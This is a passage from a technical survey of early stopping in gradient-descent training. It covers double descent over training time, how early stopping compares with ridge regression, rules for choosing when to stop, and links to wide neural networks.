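In one noiseless example, the student's features form three equally large groups, with variances falling by a factor of 100 from each group to the next. At α = 1 the test error ripples several times as it falls, and so does the training error. The eigenvalues of the training inputs form separate clusters, roughly one per scale, and each cluster has its own range of learning speeds.

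The same reasoning gives the height of the ripples. If the scales were much further apart, then after the student had fully trained the strongest group, two thirds of the answers' variance would still act as noise, and overfitting would multiply it by 3/2, giving an error of 1. After the second group, a third of the variance would remain and overfitting would multiply it by 3, again giving 1. The error would dip each time the student started on a new group and then climb back to 1, the error of an untrained student, except with the last group, where it would fall to zero.

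Their calculation also connects the error's pattern over time with its pattern over α. With three groups, the final error peaks at α of about 1/3 and 2/3, where the number of examples equals the number of features in the strongest group or in the strongest two combined. These peaks form slowly, and the one at 2/3 isn't complete until after t = 10,000. When α is near one of these values, the student's error rises to a peak over time and then barely falls, because too few examples are left for the remaining groups to correct it. This is why the plateau and the final error are both so high at α = 0.6 in the two-group table.

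### Random features

Test error can also fall a second time in the random feature model, a linear model that is closer to a neural network and trains only the weights on top of a fixed random layer. Its number of weights, N, can differ from the number of input components, so N can grow without changing the problem.

In their earlier work on this model, Bodin and Macris computed the full training curves and found two patterns. In some settings, the error falls, rises and falls again. The rise looks like a long bump spread over a wide range of training times, whereas the rise in error as model size increases is a sharp spike. In heavily overparameterised models, the error falls to a plateau, stays there for a long time, and then falls to a lower one without rising in between. Someone who stops training at the first plateau would miss the later improvement.

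Bordelon and Pehlevan find that test error in this model rises and falls near the interpolation threshold even when the answers contain no noise. In isotropic regression, the matrix that governs how the gaps between student and teacher shrink is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are perpendicular. The random layer multiplies this matrix by another random one, and the product isn't symmetric, so gaps along its eigenvectors can partly cancel. The error can then grow as the cancellation disappears, as it can with anisotropic inputs. They find that a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues gives a curve that only falls.

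The eigenvalues alone therefore don't determine whether the error falls a second time. In the two-group example, too, the eigenvalues set the speeds, but the model overfits because directions in the training set mix strong and weak features, and this mixing can't be seen from the eigenvalues alone. Predicting the curve for a particular data set requires at least the true variances of the inputs, the teacher's weight along each direction, and the number of examples.

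## How much does stopping early gain?

For isotropic inputs and an SNR of 5, stopping at the best time instead of training to the end lowers the test error by less than 0.5% at α = 0.1 and by about 70% at α = 0.9. Training to the end is a weak baseline, so a harder test is to compare early stopping with another method on the same data, and ridge regression is the natural choice.

### Where the method came from

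Applied mathematicians were the first to study early stopping, for inverse problems, where the goal is to recover a hidden cause from indirect measurements, such as a sharp image from a blurred one. Many different causes produce nearly the same measurements, so the matrix has tiny eigenvalues, and solving the equations exactly magnifies every measurement error. Landweber iteration solves such problems through many small corrections, which for least squares are gradient descent steps. Ali and colleagues trace the idea of stopping this iteration early to a 1974 paper by Otto Neall Strand. They also cite Nelson Morgan and Hervé Bourlard, who found in 1989 that early stopping worked well in training neural networks.

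In 1996 the physicists Siegfried Bös and Manfred Opper gave an exact description of early stopping in the linear model in terms of the number of training steps. Statisticians took up early stopping in the 2000s through boosting, which builds a predictor from many small corrections and can overfit if it makes too many. Some noticed that the path of gradient descent closely resembles the path of ridge regression as the penalty shrinks.

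### What each method keeps

With γ = 1/t, the fractions of the least-squares answer that the two methods keep, 1 − exp(−λt) and λ/(λ + γ), depend only on the product λt:

| λt | Learned with stopping | Learned with ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 83% | 64% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 83% |
| 20 | practically 100% | 95% |

Early stopping and ridge regression agree along weak directions but differ along strong ones, where ridge always shrinks the estimate somewhat. Early stopping learns a direction almost completely or hardly at all, with a fairly narrow range in between.

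Ali and colleagues make the difference exact by showing that the student at time t is itself the solution of a penalised least-squares problem. The penalty differs between directions, and along a direction with eigenvalue λ its strength is

λ / (exp(λt) − 1)

At t = 5, early stopping has the effect of a ridge penalty of 0.195 in a direction with eigenvalue λ = 0.01 and 0.007 in one with λ = 1, while the matching ridge regression applies a penalty of 0.2 to both. Stopping early therefore acts like ridge regression with most of the penalty removed from the strong directions, those with large λ. Whether this lowers test error depends on which directions have large teacher weights.

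### Why ridge is the benchmark for an even signal

Suppose the teacher's weights have the same variance in every direction. The least-squares answer along a direction is then the teacher's value plus an error whose variance is 1/(λ·SNR), in units of the teacher's weight variance. If both parts are Gaussian with mean zero, the best guess of the teacher's value is the average of all the values that could have produced this answer, weighted by how likely each one is. That average is the least-squares answer multiplied by

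1 / (1 + 1/(λ·SNR)) = λ / (λ + 1/SNR)

This is the ridge fraction with γ = 1/SNR. Because γ is the same in every direction, a single penalty gives the best possible guess in all of them, and no method can have a lower average error.

Without the Gaussian assumption, another method might beat ridge. For example, if most of the teacher's weights were exactly zero, a method that looked for zeros could do better. Early stopping only multiplies each component of the least-squares answer by a fixed fraction, and the average error of any such method depends only on means and variances. When the signal is spread evenly, ridge uses the best fractions, so early stopping can at most equal it.

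Advani and Saxe found a gap of under 3% at an SNR of 5. The gap is largest near α = 1, where the eigenvalues differ most. The percentage is of the total error, which includes the noise floor that both methods share. At α = 1 the lowest error is 0.558, of which 0.2 is the floor, so a 3% gap in the total would be a gap of almost 5% in the part a method can influence.

### The bounds: 1.69 and 1.22

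That comparison covers one model at one SNR. Ali and colleagues prove two bounds that hold for any training inputs and any number of examples, leaving out the noise floor:

- With t = 1/γ, the error of stopping is at most 1.69 times the error of ridge, at every point along the whole path.
- If each method uses its own best setting and the signal is even, the error of stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge.

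To prove the first bound, let x = λt. The unlearned share of the signal is exp(−x) for stopping and 1/(1 + x) for ridge. The first is never larger, so stopping's signal error is never larger than ridge's. The noise error grows with the square of the learned share, which is 1 − exp(−x) for stopping and x/(1 + x) for ridge. The ratio of these shares peaks at 1.2985, near x = 1.8, so stopping's noise error is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times ridge's. The bound holds along each direction, so it also holds for the sum.

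The second proof sets t = SNR. This is later than the best time, so the error at the best time can only be lower. Writing y for λ·SNR, the error along a direction is exp(−2y) + (1 − exp(−y))²/y with stopping and 1/(1 + y) with the best ridge penalty. The ratio of the first error to the second peaks at 1.2147, when y is about 3.2. A real data set has directions with y above and below this value, so the actual gap is usually well below 22%.

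The first bound holds for every teacher when the error is the distance between the student's and the teacher's weights, or the error on the training inputs measured against noise-free answers. For the error on new inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, the proof relies on averaging over teachers with an even signal. Ali and colleagues said it was not clear to them whether the result held for a fixed teacher.

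In their simulations, early stopping and ridge were much closer than the bounds guarantee. With 500 examples, 1,000 weights and an SNR of 1, the error of early stopping was at most 1.22 times that of ridge along the path, and the two minimum errors differed by 0.4%. When they matched the two models by the length of their weight vectors instead of by γ = 1/t, the largest ratio fell to 1.005. Nobody had a theory for this closer match at the time. Across all their set-ups, which included correlated inputs and inputs with many extreme values, the largest ratios were 1.42 with γ = 1/t and 1.04 with equal lengths.

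For an even signal, choosing between early stopping and ridge makes little difference to accuracy. Early stopping is more convenient, because one training run produces the whole range of students, while ridge needs a new solution for each penalty.

### How the best time grows with the SNR

The best time to stop training is later when the data are less noisy. For a single direction, the best time is ln(1 + λ·SNR)/λ, which grows only logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Advani and Saxe found that the best time for the whole model roughly follows the same pattern. When they plotted the exponential of the best time against the SNR, they got nearly a straight line, with the worst fit near α = 1.

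Near α = 1 the logarithm is in fact the wrong shape once the SNR is large. At α = 1 exactly, the unlearned signal at late times is about 0.40/√t, and the absorbed noise grows as 0.66√t/SNR. Their sum is smallest at t ≈ 0.6 × SNR, so the best time is proportional to the SNR. Solving for the minimum with the Marchenko-Pastur law gives these times:

| SNR | One direction, λ = 1 | α = 2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
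| 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 10 | 30 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 22 | 300 |

At α = 2 the smallest eigenvalue is 0.17. Once the SNR is high enough for the student to learn the direction with that eigenvalue well, each further tenfold increase in SNR adds a roughly constant amount to the best stopping time. At α = 1 the eigenvalues come arbitrarily close to zero, so a higher SNR always makes some weaker direction worth learning.

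The weights at the best stopping time also grow with the SNR. In experiments that compare two ways of transforming the same inputs, the linear model with larger weights sometimes predicts better, although theory usually treats large weights as a warning sign. Advani and Saxe point out that the growth with SNR can explain this. If one transformation exposes more of the signal, its model should train for longer and end up with larger weights, and it will still predict better. Small weights are therefore a good sign only when comparing models trained on the same transformed inputs.

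### When the signal is uneven

Ridge is no longer guaranteed to be optimal if the teacher's weights are larger in some directions than in others. Stopping at time t gives the best possible student for a Gaussian teacher whose weight variance along each direction is the noise variance divided by the direction-dependent penalty. For a noise variance of 0.2 and t = 5, the weight variance is 1.03 along the direction with λ = 0.01 and 29 along the one with λ = 1. Such a teacher has its largest weights where the data vary most, and early stopping beats every ridge penalty for it.

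An extreme case shows the difference clearly. There are many more examples than weights, as in Heckel and Yilmaz's model, and error is measured in units where fully fitting the noise adds 1 per feature. One strong feature, learned at speed 1, carries all the signal, with a variance of 500, and a hundred weak features, learned at speed 0.01, carry none.

| | Unlearned signal | Noise, strong feature | Noise, weak features | Total |
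|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Trained to the end | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Best ridge penalty | 1.86 | 0.88 | 1.78 | 4.52 |
| Best stopping time | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.23 |

The best ridge penalty leaves 6% of the strong feature unlearned and lets in 13% of the noise along each weak feature. Stopping at t = 4.6 does better on both, leaving 1% unlearned and letting in 4.5% of the noise. A smaller ridge penalty would leave less of the strong feature unlearned but let in more noise along the weak ones.

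Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. They show that gradient descent with early stopping dominates ridge regression, meaning that its error is at most a constant factor larger on every problem in the class they consider, and on some problems is smaller by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples.

This largely settles the question that Ali and colleagues left open about new inputs, but the constant is no longer 1.69 and has no stated value. The theorem assumes that the inputs are a mixture of independent components without extreme values, that the true relation is linear, that the signal is at most a fixed multiple of the noise, and that someone picks the right stopping time for each problem. It also averages over the signs of the teacher's weights, which the paper describes as a technical convenience.

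The problems on which ridge falls behind have variances that decline as a power law. Let the k-th strongest direction have variance k^(−a), with a above 1, and let a number r describe how strongly the signal concentrates in the leading directions. In the worst case for each r, the error above the noise floor shrinks with the number of examples P as follows:

- With early stopping, it shrinks as P^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar)) for every r, and no method of any kind can guarantee a faster rate.
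- With ridge, it shrinks at the same rate as long as r is at most 1. For r above 1 there are problems on which it shrinks no faster than P^(−2a/(1 + 2a)), whatever the penalty.

With a = 2 and r = 4, the exponents are 0.94 for stopping and 0.80 for ridge. Ignoring constants, this makes a 7-fold difference at a million examples. The gap grows slowly with the number of examples. Ridge stops benefiting from a more concentrated signal beyond r = 1, which statisticians call the saturation effect. As in the table, the cause is that the unlearned share along a strong direction shrinks exponentially with stopping but only as γ/λ with ridge.

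### A window in which the teacher is visible

Test error measures how well the student predicts. A separate question is whether the student's weights reveal anything about the teacher, and for some signals they do so only during part of the training run. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, study a linear student that predicts a list of N numbers from another list of N numbers, so its weights form an N × N matrix. The teacher's matrix has only one direction, with strength θ. Everything else in the answers is noise, and the student starts from random weights.

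The analysis uses the eigenvalues of the sum of the student's matrix and its transpose. Noise and random starting weights produce a continuous band of eigenvalues. If the teacher's direction is strong enough compared with the noise, one eigenvalue lies outside the band, and its eigenvector points partly along the teacher's direction. If none lies outside, nobody can identify the teacher's direction from the spectrum. Random matrix theorists call the change between these two cases the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

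In the main example, half of the input directions have an eigenvalue of 1 (the fast directions) and the other half have an eigenvalue of 0.01 (the slow ones). At first the random starting weights hide the teacher. Learning along the fast directions then reveals it, which lowers the strength needed for detection. Later the weights along the slow directions fit noise, whose standard deviation ends up ten times as large as along the fast ones. This widens the band and raises the required strength again.

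There are therefore three possible outcomes, depending on the teacher's strength. A weak teacher never becomes visible, and a strong one becomes visible and stays so. A teacher of intermediate strength becomes visible and later disappears, as at θ = 6 in the main example, so a student trained to the end shows no trace of the teacher's direction. The student matches the teacher best at a time strictly inside the window in which the teacher is visible.

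With as many examples as inputs (α = 1), a teacher with strength θ below 1.69 is undetectable at any stopping time. With one example per hundred inputs (α = 0.01), the threshold rises to about 41, because the starting weights along the frozen directions never decay.

This effect requires unequal input variances. When all the eigenvalues are equal, the required strength only falls during training, so a teacher that becomes visible stays visible. The test error still reaches its minimum before the end of training, so visibility is a coarser measure than test error. Coeurdoux and colleagues leave the exact link between the two to later work. Their three-way division is a conjecture, though simulations support it, including some where the eigenvalues follow a power law instead of taking two values. In the power-law simulations, teachers with θ = 2 and θ = 3 were visible for a while and one with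 θ = 10 stayed visible.

### Losses other than squared error

The comparison so far relies on formulas that exist only for least squares. A weaker version holds for any smooth convex loss, which includes the logistic loss that practitioners use for classification. Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, start from gradient descent at zero and pick any other point z in the space of weights. If the steps are small enough, each one shortens the squared distance to z by at least twice the step size times the amount by which the final loss exceeds the loss at z. Adding this up over all the steps gives

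final loss − loss at z ≤ (squared length of z − squared distance from the student to z) / (2t)

where t is again the number of steps times the step size. This pins down how good the student is by ridge's own standard. Set γ = 1/t and score the student by its training loss plus γ/4 times the squared length of its weights. Its score cannot be lower than the best possible one. It also cannot be higher than the best score any weights could get with the full γ in place of γ/4. The student is therefore always close to solving some ridge problem, within a factor of 4 in the penalty.

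The inequality concerns the training loss, and extending it to new data requires further assumptions. In models such as logistic regression, Paik and colleagues obtain a bound on the stopped student's error that shrinks at the same rate as the known bound for ridge.

Early stopping can improve on training to the end by far more in classification than in regression. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) analyses two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class, with a fixed share of the training labels flipped at random. When there are at least as many weights as examples, some linear classifier gets every training label right. Under gradient descent on the logistic loss, the weights then grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the classifier that separates the training examples by the widest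 margin.

That classifier can be poor, because the clouds overlap and some examples lie on the wrong side of the best boundary. Fitting them requires putting weight on directions unrelated to the classes. If the number of weights grows like P × ln P, every linear classifier that fits all P training labels has an error rate that exceeds the best possible classifier's by at least a constant times 1/ln P. This holds with or without flipped labels.

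With the right stopping time, the excess error shrinks much faster. When the input variances fall as 1/k², it shrinks as P^(−2/3), and no method can guarantee a better rate. Halving the excess error then takes about 2.8 times as many examples. The lower bound for a perfectly fitted classifier halves only when ln P doubles, which means going from a thousand examples to a million, for instance. In this sense, fitting all the data can need exponentially more examples than stopping early.

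In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 weights and 10% of the labels flipped, the excess error fell and then rose as the student approached a perfect fit. The theory has two important limits. Its stopping rule ends training when the weight vector is four times as long as the ideal classifier's, a length nobody knows in advance. Its lower bound is roughly P divided by the number of weights, so it becomes weak when the model is vastly larger than the data and does not rule out benign overfitting there.

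### When stopping gains nothing

With isotropic inputs, stopping early gains nothing when the answers are noise-free, or when training includes a weight decay of strength 1/SNR. Stopping early can even hurt when the fully trained student already learns too little of the signal. Wu and colleagues construct such a case, with a single strong direction that carries all the signal and at least P² weak directions that carry none. With 1,000 examples and a million weights, the strong direction has an eigenvalue of about 2, and the weak directions together act on it like a ridge penalty of 1, as in the earlier example of benign overfitting. A student trained to the end therefore learns only 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of the strong weight. The missing third adds an error of 0.11 when the signal has variance 1, even if the answers are noise-free, and stopping earlier increases this error. With a million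 examples, the fully trained student's error is still 0.04.

Such a student needs a negative ridge penalty. Setting γ = −0.8 cancels most of the unwanted 1, so the student learns 2/2.2, or 91%, of the strong weight, and the error falls from 0.11 to below 0.01. The penalty cannot go much lower, because the solution becomes unstable as γ approaches −1. Wu and colleagues credit Tsigler and Bartlett with showing, in 2023, that a negative penalty can beat the minimum-norm solution when there are many weights and little noise.

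This can also happen with moderate noise. In the benign-overfitting example, where the weak directions act like a penalty of 100, the fully trained student's error is 0.010 above the noise floor. Setting γ = −60 brings the gap below 0.005, while stopping at the best time reduces it by only about 0.0001.

Using each example only once can also help in Wu and colleagues' construction. When gradient descent reuses the same examples, the student ends up fitting them with the weak directions, which leaves no error to learn the strong one from. The weak parts of a fresh example hardly overlap with those of earlier examples, so the student cannot use the weak directions to predict it and keeps learning the strong weight. Wu and colleagues prove that the error of a single pass shrinks as (ln P)/P, while that of gradient descent shrinks no faster than P^(−0.2) at any stopping time.

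This result has little relevance to data sets of realistic size. With the step sizes in the theorem, the signal left unlearned after one pass is roughly exp(−P^0.1/ln P), which is 0.75 at a million examples, compared with 0.04 for gradient descent. The single pass overtakes gradient descent only at around 10³⁰ examples. For inputs whose variances fall quickly and smoothly, such as an exact power law, gradient descent dominates the single pass.

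All these comparisons use steps small enough that the student never overshoots the training answers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that somewhat larger steps, which make the weights swing back and forth while the training error still falls, would let gradient descent match ridge with negative penalties too. Their own construction makes this plausible. With 1,000 examples, the largest eigenvalue is about 3, so the student starts to overshoot at step sizes above 1/3, and training becomes unstable above 2/3. One step of size 0.5 moves the strong weight from zero to 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the teacher's value. The error after that step is about 0.002, compared with 0.11 after training to the end with small steps.

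## Can the stopping time be chosen from the data?

The best stopping time depends on the eigenvalues and the SNR. We can compute the eigenvalues from the training inputs, but we don't know the SNR because each answer mixes signal and noise. Most practitioners deal with this by holding out some examples. Statisticians have also devised stopping rules that use every example for training.

### Holding examples out

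The usual method is to split the examples into two parts, train the student on one, and measure its error every few steps on the other, the held-out set. The practitioner then keeps the weights with the lowest held-out error.

Holding out examples to choose the stopping time leaves fewer for training. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, calculated the effect of this for models with many more examples than weights. Late in training, the weights approach the fully trained solution along a nearly straight line. On half of the possible lines, they approach from the side away from the teacher, so the student is closest to the teacher at the very end. On the other half, they pass a point that is closer to the teacher than the solution is, but only slightly, because in many dimensions a random line runs almost at right angles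 to the teacher's direction. On average, stopping at the best moment lowers the error above the noise floor by as much as removing half a weight from the model would, which is 0.5% for a model with 100 weights.

Holding out examples costs far more than this. For 100 weights, their formula gives the following increases in error above the noise floor, compared with training on all the examples to the end:

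| Share held out | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| 2% | 27% |
| 7% | 14% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 100% |

A very small held-out set makes the choice of stopping time unreliable, and a large one leaves the student too little training data. The best fraction to hold out is about 1/√(2N), where N is the number of weights, or 7% for 100 weights. Even then, the student does worse than one trained on all the data.

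In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, the conference version of this work, Amari, Murata and colleagues trained classification networks with 108 weights. Training on all the data to the end was best above about 30 examples per weight, but with fewer examples, stopping with a held-out set improved the networks a lot. They sketch an explanation in which scarce data put the fully trained solution far from the teacher. The starting weights may then be closer to the teacher than the solution is, so nearly every training path passes a better point before reaching the solution.

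Amari and colleagues also warned that a simple split has serious disadvantages when there are no more examples than weights, because it throws away scarce information. The next table shows how serious they are in the linear model, using the formula for the lowest test error at an SNR of 5 and assuming that the held-out set gives exactly the right stopping time.

| α | All examples, trained to the end | 20% held out, best stopping time | All examples, best stopping time |
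|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.122 | 1.134 | 1.118 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.822 |
| 0.9 | 2.100 | 0.689 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.247 |

Near α = 1, the split is well worth making. At α = 0.5 and α = 2, it cancels almost all of the possible gain from early stopping, and at α = 0.1 and α = 5 it does more harm than good.

K-fold cross-validation wastes less data. It divides the examples into K parts, trains K students that each leave out a different part, and averages their held-out errors. The practitioner can then train on all the examples for the time with the lowest average. But Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that this average can be badly biased when the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples. With K = 5, each student sees only 80% of the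 data, which changes its error a lot near the interpolation threshold. At α = 1.2 and an SNR of 5, the final test error is 1.20, but the five students train at α = 0.96 and have an average error of about 5. At α = 0.9 the estimate is instead too low, at 0.99 for a true error of 2.10.

### A rule from the eigenvalues and the noise level

Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, propose a stopping rule that needs no held-out data. They study kernel regression, often with infinitely many functions of the inputs. Translated into training time t and eigenvalues λ, their rule is to continue for as long as

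noise variance × t × [sum over directions of min(λt, 1)] ≤ 1/(4e²) ≈ 0.034

where e is 2.718… and the practitioner has scaled the answers so that the teacher's squared weights add up to at most 1.

The rule compares worst-case values of the noise the student has absorbed and the signal it has not yet learned. The number min(λt, 1) is roughly the fraction of a direction that the student has learned, so the sum counts the learned directions. Multiplying the sum by the noise variance gives the noise absorbed into the student's predictions for the training inputs. The unlearned signal along each direction is λ exp(−2λt) times the squared teacher weight. Since λ exp(−2λt) is at most 1/(2et), so is the total unlearned signal. Training stops when the absorbed noise reaches a fixed fraction of this bound.

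Raskutti and colleagues prove that, for several common kernels, the error at this time is, up to a constant factor, the best that any method can guarantee. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/k², for example, the error shrinks as P^(−2/3), so eight times as many examples give a quarter of the error. Their theorem also gives a lower bound, due to the noise, on the error after the stopping time.

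They tested the rule on a V-shaped function with between 10 and 300 examples, repeating each case 10,000 times and estimating the noise variance from the data. They compared it with two other methods:

- Hold-out, with half the examples set aside.
- Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which adds a correction to the training error for the noise that the student has already fitted. The correction is 2 × noise variance × (sum of the learned fractions)/P. SURE uses all the examples but also needs the noise variance, and Raskutti and colleagues knew of no guarantee for stopping with it.

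Their rule had the lowest error of the three once there were more than 50 examples. The comparison somewhat favours it, because half is a very large share of the data to hold out. The V-shaped function also has a squared size of exactly 1, the largest the theory allows, so the rule had the right scale built in. Raskutti and colleagues say it is unclear how well the rule would do if the true function lay outside the assumed class, where hold-out and SURE might be more robust.

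Even with a guarantee that holds up to a constant factor, the rule can lose the whole benefit of stopping early. In the isotropic model with α = 0.5 and an SNR of 5, the rule, given the correct scale and noise variance, stops at about t = 0.6, where the test error is 0.92. The error is about 0.83 at the best time and 0.90 at the end of training, so following the rule is slightly worse than training to the end.

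### A rule from a bound on the test error

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, published in August 2026, do without the noise variance too. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. For linear models it is proportional to the length of the weight vector, which gives a bound that holds with high probability:

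average absolute error on new data ≤ average absolute training error + 2C × (length of the weight vector)/√P + a constant

where C is a typical length of an input. During training, the first term falls and the second grows. Hoang and colleagues compute when the sum should reach its first minimum, using only the eigenvalues and the training answers, so the practitioner can find the stopping time without training at all. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the input distribution. Its guarantee is that the computed time never comes after the first minimum of the bound, which need not be the minimum of the test error.

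In one test, they trained a network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, froze everything but the last layer, and retrained that layer's 10 weights on 10,000 images. The rule chose step 342, and the test error was lowest at step 356. The stopping time hardly mattered here, though, because the test error was 0.1166 at both steps and 0.1172 at the end of training.

The rule fails when there are more weights than examples, as Hoang and colleagues state. This follows from the bound. If the weight vector initially grows at speed s, the second term of the bound rises at a rate of 2Cs/√P, while the training error falls at a rate of at most s√(λ₁/P), where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. Their sum can therefore start to fall only if λ₁ is greater than 4C². In the isotropic model, C is 1 and λ₁ is (1 + √α)², which exceeds 4 only when α is above 1, so the computed stopping time for an overparameterised student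 is zero.

### Leaving out one example at a time

The bias of K-fold cross-validation disappears if each student is trained on all but one example. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains P students, each on P − 1 examples, tests each on its missing example and averages the squared errors. Done directly, this takes P training runs.

Ridge regression has a well-known formula that gives the leave-one-out error from a single fit to all the data. An example's leave-one-out error is its ordinary training residual divided by 1 minus the influence that its own answer has on its prediction. The formula follows from the fact that adding an example the model already predicts perfectly does not change the solution. Suppose a model has a single weight and there are two examples, both with input 1, where the first answer is 1. Fitting only the first example with γ = 1 gives a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5,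 so the model predicts 0.5 for the second. Adding the second example with 0.5 as its answer gives a weight of (1 + 0.5)/(2 + 1), which is still 0.5.

The same step fails for gradient descent. Training on the first example alone until t = 1 gives a weight of 1 − exp(−1) = 0.63. Putting the second example back with 0.63 as its answer and training again from zero gives a weight of 0.71 at t = 1, because the student's prediction is well below 0.63 early in training and the added example pulls the weight upwards. Patil and colleagues trace the failure to this early mismatch, and show that the trick works again if the added answer changes during training so that it always equals the student's current prediction.

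Generalised cross-validation (GCV) is a popular approximation to the ridge shortcut. It divides the training error by the square of (1 − s), where s is the sum of the learned fractions divided by P. Patil and colleagues prove that GCV gives the wrong test error at almost every stopping time, even for a linear teacher and isotropic Gaussian inputs. For large models with α = 0.5 and an SNR of 5, the eigenvalue formulas give:

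| Training time t | True test error | GCV estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 3.7 |
| for ever | 0.90 | infinite |

GCV would stop this student shortly after t = 1, which is too early but not disastrous. Its estimates of test error for the rest of the run are badly wrong. Late in training, only the slowest directions still have error left. Because they are a small share of all directions, squaring the average unlearned fraction makes the denominator much smaller than the numerator. With ridge regression, the unlearned fractions along all directions shrink in proportion to γ as γ goes to zero, so the ratio stays finite and GCV works.

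Leave-one-out itself does work. Patil and colleagues prove that, as P and N grow together, the largest gap between the leave-one-out estimate and the true test error goes to zero over training up to any fixed time, though not over unlimited training. The true relation between inputs and answers need not be linear. Within that period, stopping where the estimate is lowest therefore gives, in the limit, the same error as stopping at the best time. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 weights, the leave-one-out estimate stayed accurate, while GCV was far off.

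Computing time is the obstacle to choosing the stopping time by leave-one-out cross-validation. With P examples and about as many weights, k steps take on the order of P³k operations. Patil and colleagues derive an exact shortcut that takes about P³ + P²k + Pk². For 3,000 examples and 3,000 steps, the shortcut needs roughly a thousandth of the operations, but it still requires a full decomposition of the input matrix, which takes more computation than solving the regression problem directly.

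Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, avoid the P training runs in another way. They estimate the test error at a given step by taking a weighted sum of the training residuals from that step and all earlier ones, then averaging the squares of the result. The weights come from the inputs and the algorithm's update rule. Using the whole history makes sense because the correction in the two-example calculation depended on the path, not just the end point.

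Their estimate has an error of order 1/√P, so four times as many examples halve the typical error. It does not need the noise variance, allows more weights than examples, and covers accelerated gradient descent and methods that set many weights to exactly zero. The proof assumes a linear teacher with Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, and the constant in the bound depends on the number of steps. For an overparameterised linear model that roughly fits these assumptions, their method is the most practical of these because it uses every example and needs only one training run.

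### When patience runs out too early

The common rule is to stop training when the held-out error has not improved for a set number of checks, called the patience. Few people train to the end and then pick the best time. The rule saves computing time if the error falls once and then rises, but Stephenson and Lee point out that it will probably stop training before any second fall.

The patience needed depends on the slowest useful direction. In the example with a strong feature and a weak one that takes a hundred times as long to learn, the error reaches its first minimum at t = 0.8 and does not fall below that value until t = 7.6. With a check every 0.1 units of time, the rule must allow almost 70 checks without improvement. If the weak feature took a thousand times as long, the rule would have to allow about 670. In both cases, a patience of 10 or 20 checks would end training before the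 error improves on its first minimum.

In Stephenson and Lee's linear model, stopping at the first dip reduces accuracy only when α is near 1 and the noise level is intermediate, so a short patience is safe elsewhere.

Even with unlimited patience, keeping the final weights can be the wrong choice. In Pezeshki and colleagues' two-group model, a little noise at α = 0.9 makes the second dip the best place to stop. Finding that dip requires completing the run, saving copies of the weights along the way, and measuring the held-out error of each copy.

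For linear regression, the eigenvalues show how long a training run has to be. If a cluster of eigenvalues lies well below 1/t at time t, the model has yet to learn the corresponding group of directions. The eigenvalues do not show whether those directions carry signal, so the practitioner still has to train until the model learns them to find out.

The rules that use only the training set can also miss a later fall in test error. Raskutti and colleagues' versions of hold-out and SURE stop at the first increase in estimated error, and Hoang and colleagues' rule is designed to find the first minimum of its bound. As a safeguard, Hoang and colleagues give a formula for the bound's value at the end of training, and suggest that it may be worth continuing to train if this is lower than the value at the proposed stopping time.

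## Do neural networks follow the same pattern?

The models discussed so far predict with weighted sums. A neural network passes its inputs through several layers of weights with a nonlinear step between them, and for most networks there is no known formula for test error as a function of training time. Theorists have derived a link to linear regression for a few special kinds of network. For the others, the evidence comes from experiments, and finding a test error curve of the same shape is not enough to show that it has the same cause.

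### Very wide networks

When a network's weights change only slightly, its prediction changes by approximately the sum of each weight's change times the slope of the prediction with respect to that weight. While the weights stay close to their starting values, the network is therefore approximately a linear model with these slopes as its inputs. Gradient descent again learns each direction at a speed set by an eigenvalue, but the eigenvalues now come from the slopes instead of the raw inputs.

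According to Huang and Deng, a suitably scaled network with infinitely many hidden units (the units between input and output) behaves exactly like this linear model under gradient flow. Researchers call such training lazy because the hidden layers compute practically the same features throughout. The approximation leaves out feature learning, the change in what the hidden layers compute.

Heckel and Yilmaz used the lazy approximation to extend their account of the second fall to a network with two layers of weights. They proved an upper bound on its test error with a falling term and a rising term, each a sum over many directions. The two layers contribute separately to the eigenvalues, so changing one layer's starting size or step size changes when the network learns each direction.

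The theorem requires networks far wider than those used in practice. The number of hidden units must be at least of order P¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ for 100 examples, although Heckel and Yilmaz remark that a better proof could lower the exponent. The rising term in the bound also grows even when the labels contain no noise, so the bound can have a bump where the error has none.

Their simulation is more direct evidence. They trained a two-layer network on noise-free answers from a linear teacher, using inputs whose variance shrinks geometrically from one direction to the next. With equal step sizes in both layers, test error fell, rose and fell again. Making the second layer's step size 80 times smaller removed the rise and lowered the best error. Noise in the answers cannot explain the rise, because there was none, and the same is true in the noiseless linear model with strong and weak features.

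### Linear networks with several layers

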